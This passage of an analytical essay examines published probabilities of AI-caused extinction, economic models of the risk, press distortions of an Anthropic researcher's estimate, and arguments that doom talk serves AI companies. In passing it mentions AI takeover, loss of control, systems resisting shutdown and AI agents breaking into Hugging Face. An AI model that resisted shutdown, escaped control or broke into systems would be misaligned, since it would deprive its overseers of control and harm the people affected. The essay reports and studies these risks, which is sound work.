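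This shows that leaving the number out of a discussion does not make a decision neutral. But the government may instead have declined because it doubts that the measure would halve the risk, or because it thinks it has no right to impose the measure, whatever the expected benefit. One reader of the original essay noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a given policy would change the risk, which p(doom) does not measure. Forecasters have to assume some level of safety work, and companies do a lot of that work anyway because customers want products that behave as intended, so there is no obvious baseline of doing nothing to compare a new rule with.

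In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, their follow-up to the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept weighing costs against expected harm for biological risks, and think this type of calculation shows how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. Pandemics have happened many times, so the probabilities in those calculations have some basis. They reject the same method for extinction from AI because it would justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development, for even a 1% risk to billions of lives. A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance is 800,000, so the result depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

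They propose choosing policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, develops this into a case for making society more resilient without extraordinary restrictions. The implied probability hardly matters for such policies, but it does matter for a policy that would be wasteful if the risk is tiny and necessary if it is large. A government that rejects a policy of this second kind has in effect estimated the risk.

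### Uncertainty about low estimates

The weakest part of the 2024 essay is its confidence about restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk, yet they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase it. A reader commented that uncertainty cuts both ways, and asked whether policies shouldn't also help on balance if the risk turns out to be high. The essay promises arguments against restrictions in a later instalment, but those would have to be about how restrictions work, because ignorance of the risk cannot support them.

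Narayanan and Kapoor also describe Lina Khan's 15% as about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. That implies a threshold for techno-optimism of about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. They do not offer this figure as their own estimate, but if there is no evidence for 15%, the same objection applies to it.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher treats this kind of uncertainty as a reason for concern. The philosopher asks people who dismiss the risk whether they believe it is negligible or believe society should ignore it even though it isn't, and considers both positions unreasonable. The argument starts from the premise that humanity will build superintelligent AI sooner or later. *The basic argument for AI safety* presents a version that adds that nobody can be confident such AI is more than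 a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.

A commenter replied that superintelligent AI could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any one of them should start very low. That would be reasonable if this decade were like the others, but the recent speed of AI progress sets it apart. Still, the 1% is only the chance that superintelligence arrives. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction if it does would put the overall risk at 1 in 10,000 over the five years, which may or may not justify a costly policy.

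The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the theory itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that makes present judgements of its limits irrelevant. If that is right, waiting for incidents to justify each policy could mean acting too late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their essay's first paragraph that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan also counts existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

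So the argument from uncertainty refutes the claim that the risk is known to be negligible. It supports research and precautions that impose little burden, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it does not show that the case for a burdensome restriction is strong enough to justify the restriction to people who reject it.

### An economic model with the risk as an input

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In a simple version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as society keeps developing it, but each year of development also carries a fixed risk δ of killing everyone. Society chooses a number of years T, after which both the growth and the risk stop. With today's consumption set at 1, and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, it maximises

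(6 + 0.1T) × e^(−δT).

The first factor is the value of being alive at the new level of consumption, and the second is the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The best choice is T = 1/δ − 60, or zero if that is negative.

| Annual risk of extinction | Best number of years to continue | Chance of extinction over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% |
| 1.7% or more | 0 | 0% |

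If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but if the annual risk is 1.7%, it should not take the risk at all. A difference of a few words in the AI Impacts question doubled the median answer, so wording can change an estimate proportionally more than the increase from 1% to 1.7% that reverses the recommendation.

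The risk and the value of extra consumption are both disputed inputs. The formula assumes that doubling a rich person's consumption adds as much to their welfare as doubling a poor person's. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that as people grow richer, the best period at a 1% risk drops from 40 years to about four and a half. A model like this is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it would be a poor basis for law because a government could obtain almost any policy by choosing whose p(doom) to enter.

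### Falsifiability

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a more basic objection. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she says in an article carried by Scripps News. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could prove it wrong.

A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years fails Khlaaf's test, but so does any single probability between 0 and 100%, including a forecast of rain. Applying the test to individual forecasts would exclude much ordinary risk assessment. The test is fair when applied to a forecaster's method, but that raises the problem of scoring again.

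The reasons behind an extinction forecast are easier to test than the forecast itself. If someone expects catastrophe because AI systems will resist being shut down, or because AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, experiments and later events can provide evidence against those beliefs. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate agreed in advance on events that would provide such evidence, though few expected the results to change their minds much.

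Some arguments for doom cannot be tested even in this way. Nate Soares told the same reporters that the details of how AI would kill everyone do not matter, because a self-improving AI would find methods that people cannot imagine. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat a novice without predicting its moves, but they base that prediction on a long record of games, and no such record exists for superintelligent AI. Showing that one method would fail does not weaken an argument that allows for any method. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this kind of argument "handwaving". He considers it acceptable in a debate, but wants policy based on a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

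Survival provides a little evidence against forecasts of doom. In *AI #194*, Zvi expects that if 2027 passes without disaster, sceptics will say the people who warned about that year have been discredited. He thinks those who gave the warnings should lose some credibility, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 election. Silver gave her about a 71% chance and others gave her 99%, so her victory would have favoured the others by a factor of 99/71, or about 1.4.

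If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a year and a sceptic gives 0.1%, a year of survival favours the sceptic's forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. If both repeated their forecasts every year for ten years and humanity survived, the factor would grow to 2.8. High annual forecasts therefore become testable after a decade or two, but an estimate of 5% by 2100 never does.

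### Whether to stop using p(doom)

Some people who take the danger seriously also want to drop p(doom). Isaac King objected that speakers use it to mean different outcomes and deadlines, which better definitions could fix. Zvi, who uses probabilities freely, also sees a need to define terms more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the number would lack a basis even if everyone defined it the same way.

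In 2024 they urged everyone to "cut the charade of quantification". The Center for AI Safety had published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without giving a probability. They strongly disagreed with its substance but praised its bluntness. By 2026 they had given up on persuading safety advocates to stop using numbers, and said this was not their goal. They still consider the culture around p(doom) harmful, because it puts superintelligence and extinction at the centre of AI safety and draws attention away from other dangers.

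Dropping the numbers altogether would be a loss for the safety community too. The two sides in the eight-week debate largely agreed on whether powerful AI will arrive, but they might never have noticed if each person had given only a single p(doom) instead of separate forecasts of specific outcomes by fixed dates.

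## September 2026: an Anthropic researcher puts the risk above 10%

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A few hours later, a colleague replied with an estimate of the probability of human extinction, and within a day the figure was in headlines in several countries.

### The resignation and the reply

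Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He thought the work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not decide alone to build such systems.

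According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon later said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what would happen as the pressure grew. He had worked there for four months, and his shares would have vested after six.

Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. He was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability, and "could" fits almost any probability above zero.

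Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. In a follow-up post, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

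Unlike most published values of p(doom), Hubinger's has a definite outcome and a deadline. But it is only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%.

Hubinger used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" when giving the probability. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, supported the first claim. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes posts in which he wrote that AI developers believe the technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks's remark is of some interest because AI Impacts suspects that its survey reaches too few people from frontier developers, but it is one employee's impression of his colleagues.

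Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In August it had judged that misaligned models posed a low risk of exploiting a powerful organisation's systems, though with less confidence than before. Later in September, Reuters reported that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. So Anthropic officially treats such an outcome as possible, but the figure above 10% is Hubinger's own.

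### Hinton's comment

On 9 September, the BBC Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he too put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that a 10% chance seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He answered "Yes" when Derbyshire repeated this.

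Hinton's answer is weaker than a forecast of his own, because a person who finds 10% not unreasonable may think the same of 3% or 30%. Derbyshire had also included the number in the question, and people's answers tend to move towards a number they have just heard, as Luisa Rodriguez's guess about wasp stings did.

Hinton had already given CNN his range of 10 to 20% on 12 August, according to Axios, which does not give a time frame. If that range covers all future time, a 10% risk within a decade means that at least half of the danger falls in the next ten years. He probably did not mean anything so exact. He and Hubinger may also have formed their views from much the same arguments, so Hinton's agreement adds less than a second independent estimate would.

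### The number in the press

Coxon's thread had more than 125 million views by Mint's count. Hubinger's first post had more than 10 million, according to a BBC figure that International Business Times repeats. Many people who heard about the 10% estimate therefore probably got it from somebody else's account of Hubinger's post.

The Indian newspaper Financial Express reported that Hubinger's estimate was personal and not an official Anthropic forecast, that he considered the risk from current models low, and that no hard data supported the claims. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the words "I personally think" but leaves out his view that current models pose a low risk. CBS News may have published before Hubinger wrote his follow-up.

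Some news coverage attributed the estimate to more people than had made it. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger, but the summary above it credits "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". Axios's description of its explainer on p(doom) begins "After Anthropic's warning". The headline of VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, is fairer because it refers to individuals and gives no number, though one of the insiders had just left the company.

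The Greek site Newsbomb went further in *Πάνω από 10% πιθανότητα η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα*, whose summary says that Anthropic itself acknowledges the risk of extinction and admits that it has no effective plan for aligning superintelligence. Newsbomb also translated "not clearly on track" into Greek that means "it is clear that we are not on a good path", which turns Hubinger's doubt into certainty.

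Reports also described Hubinger's job differently. Stanciuc calls him "a serving executive", although she explains that the estimate is his own. McGreevy (2026) is headlined *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, but the page's title begins "Senior Anthropic official admits". Readers are likely to take an official's admission as the company's position, and people normally admit facts rather than guesses.

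Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* comes closest to presenting the estimate as a finding. Its full headline is a question about why companies can do nothing "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. The article then calls Hubinger's view a "prediction", which is misleading for a probability that may be only a little above 10%. Klainerman's October essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. It discusses Coxon's warning under the heading "AI will kill us all", although Coxon and Hubinger had both written "could".

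Axios made the opposite mistake. Its explainer opens by saying that researchers publicly acknowledge a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion.

The Los Angeles Times summary changes the deadline from "within the next decade" to "this decade", perhaps because Coxon had written about the end of the decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread between September 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 3% a year. The difference is larger still for somebody who expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet, because most of the ten-year risk would then fall in the later years.

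The summary in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) omits "more than" from Hubinger's figure and adds a condition, "without proper safeguards". Hubinger set no such condition, so his estimate should already allow for the chance that safeguards work. If someone puts the overall risk at 10% and thinks there is an even chance that adequate safeguards will arrive in time and remove the danger, they must put the risk without safeguards at 20%. Maxwell probably added the condition to make the claim milder, but it implies a more dangerous technology. Her summary does include the low risk from current models.

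About a week after the posts, Rafizadeh wrote in *AI*, an opinion piece for Arab News, that Hubinger had "reportedly assessed" the risk at above 10%. Rafizadeh also warned readers not to treat such statements as "100 percent proof". The warning is sensible, but a personal estimate is not even partial proof.

Most of these errors are in headlines, summaries and page descriptions, but the articles themselves usually quote Hubinger correctly. A small change can alter the meaning of a one-sentence estimate, as these examples show. They are not a random sample of the coverage, so we cannot tell from them how common the errors were.

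### Two different figures of 10%

In the same month, AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey. The median answer to the plain extinction question was 10%. A reader who saw both figures could easily have taken the survey as confirmation of Hubinger's statement.

| | Hubinger's post | AI Impacts' plain extinction question |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Above 10% | Median of 10% |
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
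| Deadline | Within a decade | None |
| Respondent | One safety researcher at Anthropic | Authors of papers at six leading AI venues |
| Method | Reply to a former colleague on X | Survey by email |
| Date of answer | September 2026 | December 2024 |

Every future in which AI kills everyone by 2036 is also one in which AI causes extinction or disempowerment at some time. Hubinger would therefore have to give more than 10% to the survey question as well, and probably a good deal more. The reverse does not hold. Consider a researcher who gives the survey question 10%, thinks half of that is extinction, and expects a fifth of the extinction risk to fall within ten years. For Hubinger's outcome, this researcher's probability is

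10% × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1%.

Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times as high, although both people would say "10%" if asked for their p(doom).

The forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are closer in date. In May and June 2026, its median expert gave a 5% chance, assuming rapid progress, that AI would be involved in killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave more than twice that probability to a worse outcome by a much earlier date. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the break-in may have changed some forecasts. Hubinger's statement was news because someone in his position had made it publicly, but his figure is ordinary among safety specialists. At the summit in February, the median was 25% for a broader outcome before 2100.

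People also restate the survey's figure as though it concerned only extinction. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it.

Scher left out disempowerment. If a respondent's 10% consists of 2% for extinction and 8% for disempowerment, Scher's description overstates the extinction risk fivefold. Nobody knows the real proportions, though Katja Grace has conceded that extinction may be the smaller part. The distinction may have seemed unimportant to Scher because MIRI's leaders expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to kill everyone, but many of the respondents do not share that expectation.

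Scher also added the condition that AI development continues, whereas the survey asks about future advances in AI without assuming this. A respondent who expects governments to halt development might therefore give a higher figure to Scher's version than to the original. This works against the first error, but there is no reason to think that it cancels it. "Something like" is a fair hedge about the number, but a listener could not tell from it that the outcome has changed.

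### The Palisade interviews

On 29 September, Reuters reported on a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two interviewees gave figures that the press repeated. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He presumably meant that the risk is too high to accept, not that he doubted his estimate.

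Others gave no number, at least in the press reports. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead".

The interviews cannot show what laboratory staff in general believe. According to SMARTmania, Palisade states in its FAQ that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the interviewees had worked at Anthropic. By the end of September, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It says that it broadly agrees with Coxon.

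Even without this selection, a few high figures would be unsurprising. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents to the extinction questions answered 25% or higher. If Palisade had chosen twelve of those respondents at random, the chance of finding at least one such answer would have been

1 − 0.74¹² ≈ 97%.

A journalist who reports the most striking answer from a dozen interviews will therefore nearly always report an alarming one. The interviews are more useful as evidence of how these people reason. Nanda, for example, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

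### Figures from company leaders

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put his p(doom) at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Both figures appear in the Axios explainer of 9 September, which gives neither the date nor the exact words of either statement. For both figures, it links to a LinkedIn post by Jim VandeHei, one of Axios' own writers, so readers have to look further to find out what the two men were asked.

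Axios quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI models are becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", but it gives no percentage for him. He and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.

Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky are not all estimating the same thing, although International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes their estimates as "different numbers on the same claim". Amodei's range is for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which people might survive, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods.

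| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Hinton, on Newsnight | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophic outcome | None reported |
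| Musk | About 20% | p(doom), not defined | None reported |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | If people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

Paul Christiano gave his figure in lectures in November 2026, which 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. In 2023 he had put an AI takeover at about 20%. The new figure is more than twice that, but it assumes that nobody takes significant extra precautions, and he hopes that people will do better, so it does not mean his estimate has more than doubled. He seems more worried about the near future, though. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very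 near term". The headline refers to extinction, but he was describing loss of control, which is not the same thing.

Amodei may be less worried than Hubinger, although their figures look similar. If extinction accounts for half of a 25% risk of catastrophe, and half of that extinction risk falls within ten years, the ten-year risk of extinction is about 6%, well below Hubinger's minimum. These proportions are invented, and Amodei may hold quite different views, but the possible difference is another reason not to treat Hubinger's number as Anthropic's.

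Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he has heard the same people express fear in private. If so, public estimates of the risk may be lower than what company leaders believe. Critics of the companies suspect instead that talk of extinction serves the developers' interests.

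## The charge that the figures support the authority of AI developers

Critics who think that talk of extinction benefits AI companies make several claims, often in the same article, and any one of them could be true even if the others were false. Some say that such talk distracts people from harms AI already causes. Others say that it advertises the power of the product, or that it invites rules that favour large firms. The most serious charge is that it makes the people who build AI the recognised judges and managers of the danger.

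These criticisms all concern why people publish estimates of the risk, or what happens when they do, and not whether the estimates are accurate. Suppose a company that sells flood barriers warns a town that the river has a 10% chance of bursting its banks this winter. The company may be warning the town to sell barriers, and may sell more as a result, but the chance of a flood depends on the river. Evidence that the company is greedy would be a good reason to ask someone else about the river, but it wouldn't be a reason to think the town is safe.

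### Distraction from present harms

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The harms they list are wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, company research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in Nature that made much the same complaint.

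Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

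Participants who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 for that difference, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

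This is good evidence against distraction among people who read a few headlines and answer questions straight away. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns three to extinction risk has seven left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also did not compare warnings with and without a percentage, so they can't show what a figure such as 10% adds.

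It is harder to establish whether institutions have been distracted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs the distraction argument and finds that it needs evidence at several steps. For example, someone who thinks that talk of extinction attracts investment has to show that the talk came first. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The analysis also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

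The House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some specialists also focus on risks other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single worry dominated. The survey cannot show what the experts would have chosen if nobody had warned of extinction.

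Extinction may be a poor subject for capturing public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce sustained public pressure. If so, the warnings have probably not crowded out the public's other concerns, but they have also done little to help campaigners who want governments to restrain the companies.

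### Fear as advertising

The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023) that OpenAI's frightening statements were part of its marketing. She quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who thought that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring customers away. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes the same charge about system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they trained and tested a model. One alarming story in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 omits the testers' prompts and interventions. The article suggests that such a story is better than any advertising a company could buy.

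The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times essay from June 2026, he suggests that companies may want to make their technology look powerful before they sell shares to the public, or may want to attract engineers from a culture that takes such fears seriously. In the blog post *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers existed.

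The comparison shows how strange the warnings are, but it leaves out what makes the advertising claim plausible. Catching fire makes a truck worse, whereas an AI system that could outwit its makers would presumably also be very good at the work customers pay for. A reader of the blog instead compared AI companies with fossil fuel companies that knew their product was dangerous and went to great lengths to hide it. Most companies in that position would keep quiet, so the openness of AI companies needs explaining, but sincere fear would explain it as well as marketing would.

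The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support part of the advertising claim, since people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it. This result does not show that they became more likely to buy a subscription or shares. The second experiment included a question about the perceived power of AI, but the paper's main text does not report the answers.

A finding from November 2026 is evidence that advertising is not the whole motive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, together with a private version. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had no reason to understate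 that acceleration. But a company may want to show investors rapid progress while assuring regulators that the progress is under control.

Proof of a commercial motive would be a reason to give less weight to estimates from people who own shares in AI companies and to look at estimates from people who don't, but it would not make the figures wrong.

### Rules that favour large firms

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules in its own favour. Newport repeats regulatory capture as one possible motive. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get most of their information through AI.

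A fixed cost is the simplest way for a safety rule to favour large firms. Suppose every new model must pass an audit that costs $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend 50%. An exemption for small developers would remove most of this advantage, although a start-up that wanted to train a very large model would still have to pay.

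A rule can favour large firms and still be justified. Clinical trials keep many small companies out of the drug business, but few people think new drugs should go untested. The capture claim is therefore about who gains from a rule, and does not settle whether the danger is real.

Critics also disagree about the remedy. Newport wants the US government to make its voluntary review of new models mandatory, which would impose the kind of burden that worries Sacks. Hanna and Bender want regulation based on research into present harms. So far the American evidence gives little support to the claim that AI companies have used fear to obtain strict federal rules against their competitors. Donald Trump has chosen a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies examine models before release, and has signed orders to limit regulation by the states.

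### Builders as judges and managers

Newport asks AI companies to stop presenting themselves as "the reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". The phrase describes a claim to authority. A steward looks after something on behalf of others, and if the technology is inevitable, the only decision left is who should look after it.

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that organisations pursuing artificial general intelligence use the language of safety to evade accountability while their systems centralise power. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. If they are right, a company that promises to build general intelligence safely is asking for trust that no test could justify. Hanna and Bender complain that much corporate research "hides behind trade secrecy",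 so outsiders cannot check claims about what the systems can do.

Some journalists read the companies' warnings in a similar way. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published an essay on the dangers of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz thought it looked like a threat assessment but also read as "a positioning statement". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The hobbits are trying to rouse Treebeard, so the comparison may be a plea for faster government. It could also persuade readers that only the companies can keep up with AI.

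In most dangerous industries, different people produce the evidence, judge it and decide what to do. A drug company runs the trials, but a regulator reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. American AI companies largely do all three themselves. They also write their own safety rules and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise also included tests for warning signs.

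A probability of extinction can support this arrangement through a chain of reasoning that people seldom spell out:

1. AI has perhaps a 10% chance of killing everyone.
2. The people who build it understand the danger best.
3. If one company stops, another will build it anyway.
4. A careful company would build it more safely than a careless one.
5. Therefore the careful company should build it, and should judge when it is safe.

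The percentage appears only in the first step. It makes the danger seem large enough to need managers, but it does not identify them.

### How numbers lend authority

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) examines why officials and professionals came to rely on calculation in public life. Porter argues that numbers appeal especially to unelected officials, because a decision based on a calculation looks less like a personal choice. The heads of AI companies are also unelected.

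Numbers also help people communicate with strangers. According to Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), a review of the book, Porter treats them as "strategies of communication" suited to crossing the boundaries of place and community. A few colleagues can discuss their fears at length and know how seriously to take one another, but a newspaper reader in another country who doesn't know them can still understand and repeat "10%". In IAI's *Trust in numbers*, Porter himself describes this trust as a more or less conscious decision to set complications aside to reduce ambiguity, rather than blind faith in calculation. People often do the same when they quote a p(doom) without saying what counts as doom, and by when.

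But Porter's main argument fits the authority claim less well. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) summarises it as the view that strict quantitative rules are a sign of political weakness. Trusted professionals rely on their own judgement, while those under suspicion adopt rules that anyone can check. For example, high-energy physicists, who are among the most prestigious scientists, give more weight to a careful personal assessment of one another's reliability than to published figures, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*.

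A rule for calculating costs and benefits gives an official authority, but it also limits the official's discretion, because an opponent can repeat the calculation and find a mistake. An AI researcher's p(doom) has no such rule behind it, so the researcher can change it from 10% to 20% tomorrow. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter's interviewer suggested that professionals who create strict rules may reduce their own authority, and Porter agreed that there is power in being allowed to deviate. A p(doom) therefore looks like the figures Porter studied but leaves its author as free as any trusted expert. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about pseudo-quantification.

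Companies have also published figures that outsiders could criticise. To assess the dangers of automated AI research, Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the use of its models in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed and divided up the subject, and because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic used the survey to support its own assessment of the danger, much as the authority claim would predict, but publishing the results also gave METR grounds for rejecting that assessment.

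### The careful builder

Suppose a careful company would create a 10% risk of extinction by building superintelligent AI, and its rival would create a 20% risk. If it is certain that exactly one of them will build it, the careful company should be the one, because that halves the risk. But if both could be persuaded or forced to stop, the risk from them would be zero, and the careful company would add ten percentage points by going ahead.

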